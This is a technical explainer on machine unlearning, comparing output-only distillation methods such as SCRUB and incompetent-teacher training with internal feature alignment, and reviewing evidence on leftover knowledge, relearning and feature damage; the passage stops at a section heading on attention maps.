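# Preserving model robustness under machine unlearning through internal feature alignment

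## What is machine unlearning, and what does robustness mean for an unlearned model?

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training set. Part of the demand for it comes from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for their personal data to be deleted, but deleting a photograph from a company's database does not change a neural network that has already learned from it. Developers may also want to remove mislabelled images, outdated records, or examples that an attacker secretly added to the training data.

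The simplest way to unlearn examples is to delete them from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. This removes their influence exactly, but repeating it for every request takes too much compute, so much of the research is on approximate methods that adjust the existing model with brief extra training.

The full training set $D$ is divided into the *forget set* $D_f$, which contains the examples whose influence should be removed, and the *retain set* $D_r$, which contains the rest. The *retrained model* $A(D_r)$ is the model that a learning algorithm $A$ produces from scratch on $D_r$ alone. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Machine Unlearning*, define success by this model: the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from it.

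By that definition, a good unlearned model often still classifies forgotten examples correctly. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) removed a random 1 percent of the training images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and trained a new model on the rest. The new model misclassified 5.85 percent of the removed images, close to its 6.8 percent error on test images. It was trained on neither group, but it classified most of both correctly because it had learned what cats and trucks look like from other images.

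Raising the error on the forget set far above the retrained model's can compromise privacy. An attacker using membership inference tries to tell from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training set. Guessing is right half the time, so Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, give 50 percent attack accuracy as the target for effective unlearning. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, point out that conspicuously poor performance on an example can reveal that someone asked for its deletion. For privacy, they therefore want the error to match the retrained model's. For removing a harmful bias, they want the highest error possible, since the model should never repeat the unwanted label.

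The retrained model is an imperfect standard of comparison. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) stresses that training involves chance, so the same data can produce a distribution of retrained models. Kurmanji and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that training on two datasets with nothing in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so being close to the retrained weights does not prove forgetting. Still, it is hard to study robustness without this comparison. A model may become more fragile simply because it has less data to learn from, and only retraining shows how much of the loss is due to that.

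There are two main kinds of deletion request. In *sample unlearning*, the forget set might be one person's photographs, and the model keeps all its labels. In *class unlearning*, the forget set contains every example of a label. *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning* (Choi and Na, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gender classifier. Removing the class "male" leaves the classifier with only one possible answer, whereas removing one man's pictures should not affect its ability to classify gender. In sample unlearning, a model retrained without the forget set scores about as well on that set as on new data. In class unlearning, the retrained model scores zero on the forget set because it was never trained on the label.

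Giving the forgotten class zero probability is not enough to match a model retrained without that class. Given an example from the class, the retrained model spreads its probability over the remaining classes, with more going to similar ones. The doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) shows that methods that focus only on the forgotten label fail to reproduce this spread, and that a membership inference attack can exploit the mismatch.

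Removing a subclass falls between the two kinds. *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset whose 20 broad labels each cover five narrower categories, and retrained a small image network without one category at a time. Accuracy on "rocket", which belongs to a vehicle label, fell from 82 to 3 percent. Accuracy on "baby" fell only from 93 to 82 percent, because the network still learned the "people" label from pictures of boys, girls, men and women. No single accuracy figure can therefore be the goal for every forget set.

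### Teachers, students and two output-only methods

Many approximate methods borrow from knowledge distillation, in which a *student* network learns to reproduce the outputs of a *teacher* network. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* to compress a large network into a small one.

A classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

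$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give about 87, 12 and 2 percent at $T=1$, but 51, 31 and 19 percent at $T=4$. This raises the small probabilities, which carry information that a label lacks. Given an image of a BMW, a network may assign "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio between them reflects what the network has learned about which things are similar.

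An experiment by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits shows how much information passes this way. A small network made 146 test errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also matched the outputs of a larger network, which itself made 67. When they left every 3 out of the images used for distillation, the small network still recognised 98.6 percent of test 3s after a correction to one bias term. This is a risk for unlearning, because a teacher trained on a class can pass on some of what it learned about that class through its outputs on other classes.

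The usual measure of disagreement between a teacher's probabilities $t$ and a student's probabilities $s$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,s) = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and it grows when the student gives little probability to a class that the teacher rates as likely. If the teacher gives three classes a third each and the student gives them 87, 12 and 2 percent, the divergence is about 1.04. Training that lowers this figure pushes the student towards giving the classes equal probability.

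Chundawat and colleagues built their method on that push. Their student starts as a copy of the original model and has two teachers. The competent teacher $T_c$ is the original model, frozen. The *incompetent teacher* $T_i$ has random weights, so its predictions carry no knowledge of the data. With $u=1$ for an example in the forget set and $u=0$ for one in the retain set, the loss is

$$L(x,u) = (1-u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_c(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + u\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_i(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big)$$

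where $S(x)$ is the student's output. One pass over the forget set and 30 percent of the retain set was enough for the subclass experiments. On "rocket" the student ended at 2 percent against the retrained model's 3, while its accuracy on the retain set stayed within a point of the original's. The membership figures match less well. The attack's membership probability for the forgotten rockets was 0.98 on the original model, 0.52 on the retrained one and zero on the student. Chundawat and colleagues count the low value as protection, but measured against retraining it is an overshoot.

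SCRUB, the method of Kurmanji and colleagues, needs only the original model as teacher. Let $d(x)$ be the KL divergence between the original model's prediction and the student's, and $\ell$ the ordinary classification loss. With $N_r$ retain examples and $N_f$ forget examples, the student minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r} d(x) \;+\; \frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell\big(S(x),y\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in D_f} d(x)$$

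in which $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are adjustable weights. The first two terms hold the student to the original model and to the true labels on the retain set. The minus sign before the third rewards it for moving away from the original on the forget set. Here the methods differ in kind: an incompetent teacher gives the student a place to go, while SCRUB says only which way to leave. In practice the opposing terms made the loss oscillate, so Kurmanji and colleagues alternate passes over the forget set with passes over the retain set and finish with several retain passes alone. For privacy they add a "rewind". They save the model after every pass, then go back to the version whose forget error comes closest to the final model's error on held-out examples of the same kind.

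Reports conflict on how well the two methods work. Kurmanji and colleagues found that the incompetent-teacher method failed to forget and damaged accuracy in their bias-removal tests. When Choi and Na removed individuals from a classifier that sorts faces into eight age groups, the incompetent-teacher student did forget, but its test accuracy fell to 37 percent, against 63 for the original model and 61 after retraining. SCRUB kept its accuracy at 63 percent, but its score on their measure of forgetting was closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. On their gender task, the incompetent-teacher student lost no accuracy. The results evidently depend a good deal on the task and the tuning.

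Both methods use *output-only matching*, meaning that each loss depends only on the model's final predictions. Training still changes the hidden layers, because the gradient of the loss flows back through the whole network. But any hidden activations that produce the right probabilities on the training examples give the same loss.

### What papers mean by robustness

Unlearning researchers use "robustness" to mean at least five different properties, and a result about one may provide no information about the others.

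In image classification, robustness most commonly means resistance to adversarial examples. An attack takes an input $x$ and searches for a small change $\delta$, with $\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon$, that makes the model give a wrong label. *Adversarial accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This number is hard to interpret without the size limit $\epsilon$ and the name of the attack, because a weak attack makes any model look more robust than it is. High accuracy under perturbation is desirable on test images but can be a fault on the forget set. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes unlearned models that agree with the retrained model on a forgotten image but recognise more of its slightly altered variants than the retrained model does, which the paper calls residual knowledge.

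To measure accuracy on corrupted or shifted inputs, testers add noise, blur or fog to the images, or collect new ones under different conditions, and count the correct answers. This involves no adversary, so the result describes performance under ordinary bad conditions, whereas adversarial accuracy describes the worst case that an attack could find.

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a few altered pixels, to some training images and labels them with a class of the attacker's choosing. The *backdoor success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model later assigns to that class, and lower is better. Unlearning research also uses this rate to test forgetting. Li and colleagues describe a check in which people plant triggers in their own data, request deletion, and then test whether the triggers still work. When the backdoored images are the forget set,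 a falling success rate measures how well the model has forgotten them. It gives no evidence about robustness to any other attack, and a model too damaged to recognise anything can also have a low rate.

A model can be robust in one of these ways and fragile in another. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined networks that had undergone adversarial training, the standard defence against adversarial examples, on the large image collection ImageNet. The paper looked for "natural" backdoors, which are triggers that work even though nobody planted them. The trigger it found in a network trained to resist perturbations of size 3.0 succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a network trained to resist only size 1.0. This pattern did not continue at size 5.0, where the only trigger it found was too large to count as a valid attack.

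The evidence on planted backdoors is also mixed. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports that, according to several earlier studies, models hardened against certain adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. However, *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that adversarial training can protect against backdoors if the type of perturbation suits the backdoor. Robustness to adversarial attacks and robustness to backdoors therefore need to be measured separately.

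Language models add a fourth property, *retain-robustness*, which Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) define in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* as the ability to keep answering ordinary questions that contain words from the forget set. They measure it by replacing one wrong option in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in a forget set about dangerous biology. The correct answer stays the same, so any drop in accuracy comes from the inserted term, and accuracy did drop for the unlearned models they tested. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for the same weakness, also combines a forget question and a retain question in a single query.

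Finally, robustness can mean *resistance to relearning*, which concerns the forgetting itself more than how well the model otherwise works. Testers train the unlearned model further and measure how readily the lost knowledge returns. A model's outputs can suggest that it has forgotten something even when it can easily relearn it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), models unlearned with an incompetent teacher had 0 percent accuracy on eight of ten forgotten classes and less than 20 percent on the other two. After one relearning attack, accuracy on these classes was between 70 and 98 percent.

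Such recoveries have to be compared with the retrained model's, because a network trained on nine digits will learn a tenth quickly whether or not it has been trained on it before. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) reports relearning scores with the digit 3 as the forgotten class. The original model scored 0.975, SCRUB's student 0.972, and models retrained without any 3s between 0.94 and 0.96. The student's high score is therefore weaker evidence of failed forgetting than it would seem alone.

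### The claim about internal features

*Forgetting to Witness* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) connects unlearning with robustness in federated learning, where many users train a shared model without pooling their data and one of them later asks for deletion. Wang and colleagues write that existing methods align only the model's predictions and neglect how it processes data internally, which "significantly weakens the model's robustness". Their examples include the incompetent-teacher method of Chundawat and colleagues. They propose *internal alignment*, which adds a term to the loss that pulls the student's attention maps towards those of a teacher. These maps show where a layer responds strongly to an image.

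The claim is that output-only matching weakens robustness, presumably by disturbing hidden features that the model's other abilities depend on, and that keeping those features close to a suitable target prevents the damage. Either part could be true without the other. Matching only the outputs might not affect robustness in most networks, or it might cause damage that feature alignment doesn't prevent.

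Some evidence suggests that output-only training displaces features. *RULER* (2026) trained a student on tabular data to match a randomly initialised teacher on the forget set. The student passed the output-level tests at all three forget-set sizes. But at the smallest size, 1 percent of the data, it pushed the forgotten records further from the retain set in its internal representation than four other approximate methods did. Displaced features do not necessarily make a model less robust, and the experiment did not depend on their doing so.

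Wang and colleagues' measurements do not settle the point. They report accuracy, backdoor success, membership inference and the distance between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions. The backdoored images in their experiments are the ones the model has to forget, so backdoor success measures forgetting, as does membership inference. They do not report adversarial accuracy or accuracy on corrupted images. A direct test would train two students from the same original model with the same forget set and the same output loss, give only one of them the alignment term, and attack both in the same way. It would also attack the retrained model in that way, to show how much robustness would have been lost anyway by training without the forgotten data.

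## Why can correct outputs hide changed or damaged internal features?

A classifier's last hidden layer turns an input $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, and a final linear layer, the *readout*, turns that vector into one score per class. The readout can discard information about the input but cannot add any, so comparing outputs can miss differences that comparing features would find.

Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Unlearning via Representation Erasure Using Domain Adversarial Training*, give the formal version of this argument. They take their definition of closeness from privacy research. Two probability distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-close if, for every event $B$,

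$$\mu(B) \le e^{\varepsilon}\nu(B)+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \nu(B)\le e^{\varepsilon}\mu(B)+\delta$$

Unlearning and retraining each produce a distribution over possible models, and good unlearning brings the two close together. A tester can compare them by their weights, their hidden features or their losses on the forget set. Applying the same computation to two distributions cannot push them further apart, a standard result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Because losses are computed from weights, comparing weights is the stricter test, and models with similar losses may still have very different weights. Sepahvand and colleagues conclude that comparing losses can give a "more optimistic" view of unlearning. They state the inequality for weights and losses, and treat the last hidden layer as a practical middle option because raw weights are hard to compare.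 For example, reordering the neurons in a layer changes the weights but not the function.

For features, the argument needs one more condition, which is that both models use the same readout. If $W$ is the shared readout matrix, then

$$\|W h(x) - W h'(x)\| \le \|W\|\,\|h(x)-h'(x)\|$$

so close features give close outputs. Two models with identical features but different readouts can disagree completely.

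Two models can produce the same outputs from different features, even when they share the same readout $W$. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves this by taking a retrained model and adding a non-zero vector $z_0$, for which $Wz_0=0$, to the features $h$ of every example in the forget set. Since $W(h+z_0)=Wh$, every output stays the same, although all the forget set's features have moved. Such a vector exists whenever the hidden layer has more units than there are classes. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 units in its last hidden layer, so with ten classes there are at least 502 independent directions in which its features can move without changing any output. The proof shows only that such a model can exist, and experiments are needed to determine whether unlearning produces one.

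### An example with one hidden unit

Consider models with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and one hidden unit. In every training example $x_2=0$.

| Model | Hidden unit | Readout | Output | Hidden unit on training inputs | Change in output when $x_2$ rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1$ | 1 | $x_1$ | $x_1$ | 0 |
| B | $0.1x_1+x_2$ | 10 | $x_1+10x_2$ | $0.1x_1$ | 1 |
| C | $x_1+10x_2$ | 1 | $x_1+10x_2$ | $x_1$ | 1 |

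All three models give the same output on every training input, so matching outputs alone cannot distinguish them. B's hidden unit responds weakly to $x_1$, and the large readout that compensates for this also magnifies any disturbance in $x_2$. If A is the teacher, a loss that compares hidden units penalizes B, because $0.1x_1$ differs from $x_1$. But it does not penalize C, which computes the same function as B and is just as fragile. Matching features at given points therefore rules out some models but does not determine how the remaining ones behave nearby. To rule out C, the loss would have to compare the hidden units on inputs where $x_2$ is not zero.

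Feature matching can also reject a harmless model. For example, a model with a hidden unit of $2x_1$ and a readout weight of 0.5 computes the same function as A on every input, but its features are twice as large as A's.

### Two different faults

Papers on this subject often report a "mismatch" between the features of an unlearned model and those of a retrained one, a term that covers two faults with different consequences.

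Correct outputs can hide two faults in a model's internal features. The first is *knowledge left inside*, where the features still carry what the model learned from the forget set even though its outputs no longer show it. This matters for privacy and for resistance to relearning. The second is *damage to useful features*, where unlearning has degraded features that the model needs for the retain set or for new inputs. Only the second fault bears directly on the claim that matching only outputs weakens robustness. A model can have either fault without the other, and its features can also change harmlessly.

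### Knowledge left inside: class unlearning

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, looked for knowledge left in image classifiers after class unlearning. They froze a model's features and trained a new readout, called a *linear probe*, on the full dataset, including the forgotten class and its labels. If the new readout recognises the class, the features still separate it from the others.

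The main test removed one class from CIFAR-10 at a time and averaged the results over all ten classes. One method, random-label training, trains the model on forget images with randomly chosen wrong labels. Another, NegGrad+, raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. After either of these methods, or after SCRUB, the model's own accuracy on the forgotten class was 0 percent. The probe's accuracy was 92.49 percent after random-label training, 74.79 percent after SCRUB and 67.09 percent after NegGrad+, compared with 94.02 percent for the original model. During random-label training, the output accuracy fell to zero within the first few steps, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed.

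Gao and colleagues attribute this to *feature-classifier misalignment*, in which the readout turns away from the forgotten class while the features mostly stay where they were. Their argument starts from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears when training continues until the training error is almost zero. Each class's image features gather at their mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and each class's readout weight vector points along its mean. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is $-1/(K-1)$, or $-1/9$ for ten classes.

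Suppose that NegGrad, which works like NegGrad+, now unlearns class $k$ while all the class means $\mu$ stay fixed. Gao and colleagues prove that the best readout then has weight vectors

$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\mu_k, \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\mu_i+\beta\mu_k \quad (i\ne k)$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's weight vector points directly away from the images of that class. Its cosine with their features is $-1$, the lowest possible value, so a classifier that picks the best-aligned class never picks $k$. The other classes barely suffer. With $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$, chosen here for illustration, each retained class's vector still has a cosine of 0.97 with its own mean. Accuracy on the forgotten class falls to zero although no feature has moved.

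The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, so it shows that changing the readout is enough, not that ordinary unlearning changes only the readout. To test whether changing the readout is enough in practice, Gao and colleagues ran the same methods while updating only that part. With random labels, SCRUB and NegGrad+, accuracy on the one forgotten CIFAR-10 class again fell to 0 percent, and accuracy on the other classes was slightly higher than when the whole network could change. These models pass the usual output tests even though their features are identical to the original model's. The approach worked less well in some harder cases. For instance, when the forgotten class came from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, readout-only SCRUB still had an average accuracy of 5 percent on that class.

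When the whole network can change, misalignment between the features and the readout is only part of the explanation. Probe scores fell by 19 points under SCRUB and by 27 under NegGrad+, so those methods also altered the features. Unlearning with random labels best fits the explanation that the features stay intact but the readout is misaligned with them.

### What a probe score means

Neither a high probe score nor fast relearning proves by itself that forgetting failed. On the same CIFAR-10 task, the retrained model had a probe score of 77.35 percent on a class it was never trained on, because its features transfer to new classes. The random-label model scored about 15 points higher than the retrained model, SCRUB scored close to it, and NegGrad+ scored 10 points lower, so only the random-label model shows clear signs of leftover knowledge in this test.

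The comparison changes with the dataset. When Gao and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-100, the probe scored 85.2 percent on the retrained model and only 75 percent on the original, which had trained on the class. The forget sets in that experiment were small, and the scores varied widely between classes. The evidence of leftover knowledge is much stronger for Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. When they removed 20 of its 200 classes, the probe scored 30 percent on the retrained model and between 54 and 58 percent on models unlearned with random labels, SCRUB and NegGrad+. In networks first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, the probe was almost useless for CIFAR-10 because it scored 97.7 percent on a model retrained without the class and 98.2 percent on the original.

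Probe scores also depend on the experimental setup. Yong and colleagues also removed a class from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, but their retrained model scored only 45.14 percent, 32 points lower than Gao and colleagues' retrained model. Yong and colleagues started from a network already trained on CIFAR-100 and trained their probe for just ten passes at a low learning rate. A probe score should therefore be compared with the score of a retrained model from the same experiment. Compared this way, the two studies agree about SCRUB, which scored 46.02 percent in Yong and colleagues' test, close to their retrained model. Two other methods, SSD and Amnesiac, scored 70 and 75 percent, well above retraining.

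A model does not always relearn faster when a probe finds more leftover knowledge in it. Yong and colleagues trained the unlearned models on five images of the forgotten class and counted the passes needed to reach 90 percent accuracy on that class. SSD's models took 25 to 35 passes, and the retrained models that reached the threshold took 44 to 48. Amnesiac's models never reached it, despite their higher probe score. SCRUB's models reached it in four or five passes, but by then their accuracy on all the other classes was zero, so they may have learned to give every image the same label.

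*RULER* measures leftover knowledge without a probe. Its main metric measures the similarity between the feature vectors that the unlearned and retrained models produce for the same record, then subtracts the median similarity for retained records from the average for forgotten ones. Four methods passed the output tests on tabular data, but this metric showed significant differences in 10 of 12 combinations of method and forget-set size. The effects were small and sensitive to the use of the median. Replacing it with the mean reduced the number of significant results in a simpler test from 12 of 12 to 3 of 12. The metric also does not show whether a forgotten record has moved too little or too far, so *RULER* adds a second metric that ranks how close each forgotten record lies to its nearest retained neighbour. An average rank above 0.5 suggests leftover memorisation, and one below 0.5 means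 unlearning has pushed the records too far.

### Forcing the features to change

To prevent forgetting from happening only in the readout, Gao and colleagues replace the readout with a *class-mean classifier*, whose weight vector for each class is the centred and normalised mean of that class's features. They recompute the means after every pass through the data and hold the classifier fixed in between. Its weights can no longer change independently of the features, so any fall in accuracy has to come from the features.

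The results on CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, in percent accuracy on that class, were:

| Method | Probe, ordinary readout | Outputs, class-mean classifier | Probe, class-mean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.49 | 80.70 | 85.71 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 33.78 | 60.68 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 54.50 | 68.02 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 12.91 | 31.16 |

UNSIR first trains on noise designed to disrupt the forgotten class, then repairs the model on retained data. It changed the most, and accuracy on the retained classes stayed near 92 percent. But the modified versions of all four methods left some output accuracy on the forgotten class, while the ordinary versions had reduced it to zero or nearly zero.

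The class-mean version of random labels stayed at 85.71 percent, above the retrained model's 77.35. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that the class-mean versions consistently leave less information about the forgotten class in the features than retraining does. They also treat lower percentages as better and suggest that a method could outperform retraining this way. If the goal is to match the retrained model, UNSIR's 31 percent is far too low, because its features separate the forgotten class much less well than those of a network that never saw it. Gao and colleagues did not test whether the change in features made the models more or less robust to altered images.

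### Knowledge left inside: the same outputs from different starting weights

In most unlearning experiments, the unlearned model's outputs only roughly match the retrained model's, so imperfect matching could explain any leftover knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) removed most of that doubt by using an ideal model as the teacher.

They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), half English and half Korean. The ideal model had the same design but was trained only on the English half. They then trained two student models to match the ideal model's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' outputs came very close to the ideal model's, with a KL divergence near zero.

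Next they trained the teacher and both students on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates, and judged each model by its fastest recovery. The student with the bilingual starting weights relearned Korean quickly, while the randomly initialised student relearned it about as slowly as the ideal model. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

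The two students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning must come from what was carried over in the old weights. This is strong evidence that knowledge remained inside the model, although Lee and colleagues inferred it from relearning speed and did not measure the hidden features. The result does not show whether useful features were damaged. "Robustifies" in the title refers to resistance to relearning, and Lee and colleagues did not attack the models with altered inputs.

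The finding also held with realistic teachers. When Lee and colleagues unlearned a model by ordinary methods and then distilled it into a randomly initialised network, the new network relearned more slowly than the unlearned one. Since this costs almost as much as training from scratch, they also tried damaging the old weights only in part. If $\theta$ stands for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the student starts from

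$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\theta+\alpha\beta N$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network to discard and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger $\alpha$ gave more resistance to relearning and needed more compute. The strongest setting matched the resistance of a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the compute. In a test on a larger pretrained model, where they could afford only a little distillation, the treated models scored 4.88 percent lower on MMLU.

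Lee and colleagues removed leftover knowledge by breaking up the old network, but an alignment term whose teacher is the original model holds the old features in place. This might protect useful features while also making the forgotten knowledge easier to relearn.

### Damage to useful features

The idea that brief training can harm good features predates its use in unlearning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) adapted pretrained image networks to new tasks and compared full fine-tuning, which updates every layer, with training only a new readout. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning was more accurate on test images like the training images (85 percent against 83) but less accurate on images from a different source or in a different style (59 percent against 66).

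When a two-layer linear network is fine-tuned, the gradient changes its features only in directions that appear in the training inputs. Features in other directions stay the same, while the readout adjusts to the changed ones. For example, suppose the correct output is $x_1+x_2$, the pretrained hidden unit already computes $x_1+x_2$, and $x_2=0$ in all the training data. If only the readout is trained, starting from zero, it reaches 1 and the model is correct on all inputs. Full fine-tuning from the same start also changes the coefficient of $x_1$, so the hidden unit becomes about $1.27x_1+x_2$ and the readout about 0.79. The output is then about $x_1+0.79x_2$, which is correct on every training input but wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero.

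Kumar and colleagues largely avoided the problem by training the readout first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this improved accuracy on the shifted images by 10 points and changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Fine-tuning did no harm when the pretrained features were poor or the new images were very similar to the training images.

They did not study unlearning, where an important difference is that the student starts with a readout that already suits the retain set. The retain loss therefore changes the student little at first. Early changes come mainly from the forget set, where the new targets contradict the old outputs.

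The same calculation does support internal alignment. Suppose the student starts with the hidden unit $b_1x_1+b_2x_2$ and the readout $v$. Training on inputs with $x_2=0$ never changes $b_2$, and matching the outputs fixes only the product $vb_1$. Training could therefore halve $b_1$ and double $v$ without changing the training outputs, but this would double the model's sensitivity to $x_2$, which is $vb_2$. An alignment loss that fixes $b_1$ also fixes $v$, and so preserves the model's behaviour away from the training inputs as well. Model C does not undermine this argument, because a student that starts as Model A cannot become Model C by training on these inputs. Real networks share weights between many directions, so the protection there is at best approximate.

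### Measuring the damage after unlearning

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, provide the most direct evidence of damage. They first prove that a hidden difference in features can come to light as soon as someone updates the readout. One gradient step on example $x_i$, with step size $\eta$, changes the prediction for $x_j$ by

$$-\eta\,\big(h(x_j)\cdot h(x_i)\big)\,g_i$$

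where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output. If two models have the same outputs, they have the same $g_i$. They will stay in agreement after every such step only if the products $h(x_j)\cdot h(x_i)$ are also the same for all pairs of examples. In the one-unit example, these products are 100 times larger for A than for B, so a single step that shifts A's prediction by 1 shifts B's by 0.01.

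The main experiments used a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. The researchers removed 20 percent of the training data with each of eight unlearning methods, froze the resulting features and trained a new readout to classify 102 kinds of flower. The model retrained without the removed data reached 90.29 percent accuracy and the original reached 89.71, so losing the data did not itself lower accuracy. One unlearning method nearly matched the original at 89.69 percent, while the other seven scored between 75.46 and 85.61.

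Those seven models had lost something useful that was unrelated to the forget set. One of them, which scored 79.62 percent, was simply fine-tuned on the retain set, with no loss term for the forget set, so some of the damage evidently comes from the extra training and not from the instruction to forget. Models that lacked more of the retrained model's features generally did worse at flower classification, with some exceptions. When Dolgova and colleagues restored the missing features and removed surplus ones, the models' behaviour generally moved closer to the retrained model's, which suggests that the feature differences helped cause the differences in behaviour. Flower classification tests how well features transfer to a new task, and adversarial accuracy might behave differently.

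Yong and colleagues found more obvious damage with UNSIR. Their probe scored 98.26 percent on the retained classes for the retrained model but only 23.91 percent for UNSIR. The outputs also showed this damage, since UNSIR's ordinary accuracy on those classes had fallen to 27.55 percent. SCRUB's accuracy on the retained classes was 98.98 percent at the output and 98.08 percent under the probe, about as high as with retraining. Yet the arrangement of its features differed more from that of the retrained models than ten retrained models differed from one another. SCRUB's features had changed, but neither accuracy figure shows that they were any worse.

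Dolgova and colleagues also raise a problem for any method that holds features in place, because the original model's features may not be the right ones to keep. They construct a dataset in which each example has a shortcut that always gives the correct label, and two other numbers whose product agrees with the label in the retain set and contradicts it in the forget set. The two groups cancel out in the full data, so the original model learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without the forget set, which can be an arbitrarily small share $\varepsilon$ of the data, learns to use the product, and with long enough training the product outweighs the shortcut completely. Unlearning with random labels, even with added training on the retain set, leaves the shortcut stronger than the product by a factor of $(1-\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon)$, which is almost 50 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent.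 A student aligned to the original model's features would also be held to the shortcut.

That dataset is artificial, and the flower experiment suggests the problem may be milder in practice. On a scale where zero means none of the retrained model's features are missing, the original model scored 0.049 and the eight unlearned models scored between 0.050 and 0.160. On those images, at least, the original model approximated the retrained model's features better than any of the unlearned models did.

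## How does unlearning with attention map alignment work?

Wang and colleagues designed their method for federated learning, in which each user trains a copy of the shared model on their own device and sends only the updated weights to a server. The server averages the weights into a new global model and sends it back for another round.

When a user asks for deletion in round $t$, the method uses two networks, a student and a teacher. The student starts as the current global model, with weights $\omega_t$. The teacher has the global model's weights from before any training, $\omega_0$, which makes it an incompetent teacher like that of Chundawat and colleagues. The student then trains on the forget set alone. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the forget set was 2 to 12 percent of the 50,000 training images, so one pass covers 1,000 to 6,000 images, compared with at least 44,000 for each pass of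 retraining.

*Goldfish* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gave the two networks the opposite roles. The trained global model was the teacher, and a freshly initialised student learned from it only on the retain set. This is a faster form of retraining, and it needs the retained data. The three-part loss in the 2026 method does not use that data, so it does not depend on how the student treats retained images.

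### The three-part loss

The student minimises a weighted sum:

$$L = \mu_D L_D + \mu_A L_A + \mu_H L_H$$

$L_D$ compares the student's outputs with the teacher's, $L_A$ compares their attention maps, and $L_H$, the "hard" loss, raises the student's error on the forget set.

The distillation loss is the cross-entropy between the two networks' output probabilities, $t$ for the teacher and $s$ for the student:

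$$L_D = -\sum_{x\in D_f}\sum_i t_i(x)\log s_i(x)$$

It differs from the KL divergence by an amount that depends only on the teacher. Since the teacher stays fixed, both give the student the same gradients.

For the hard loss, let $\ell(x)=-\log s_y(x)$ be the ordinary classification loss, where $y$ is the label of $x$ in the training data. Normal training lowers $\ell$. The hard loss has the opposite sign, so minimising it raises $\ell$:

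$$L_H = -\sum_{x\in D_f}\ell(x)$$

The distillation and hard losses conflict. If the untrained teacher gives each of ten classes a probability of 10 percent, a student that matches it has $\ell = \log 10$, or about 2.3, on every example. The distillation loss is lowest at that point, but the hard loss keeps falling as the label's probability approaches zero. When Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the loss, they gave each a weight of 0.33. At equal weights the hard loss outweighs the distillation loss, so lowering the label's probability always reduces their sum.

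Whether that is a good target depends on the forget set. A backdoored image carries the attacker's label, which a retrained model would rarely choose, so it makes sense to lower that label's probability. But a retrained model would usually still recognise an ordinary photograph of a cat, so pushing the probability of "cat" towards zero lowers it further than retraining would.

### The attention map and the distance between maps

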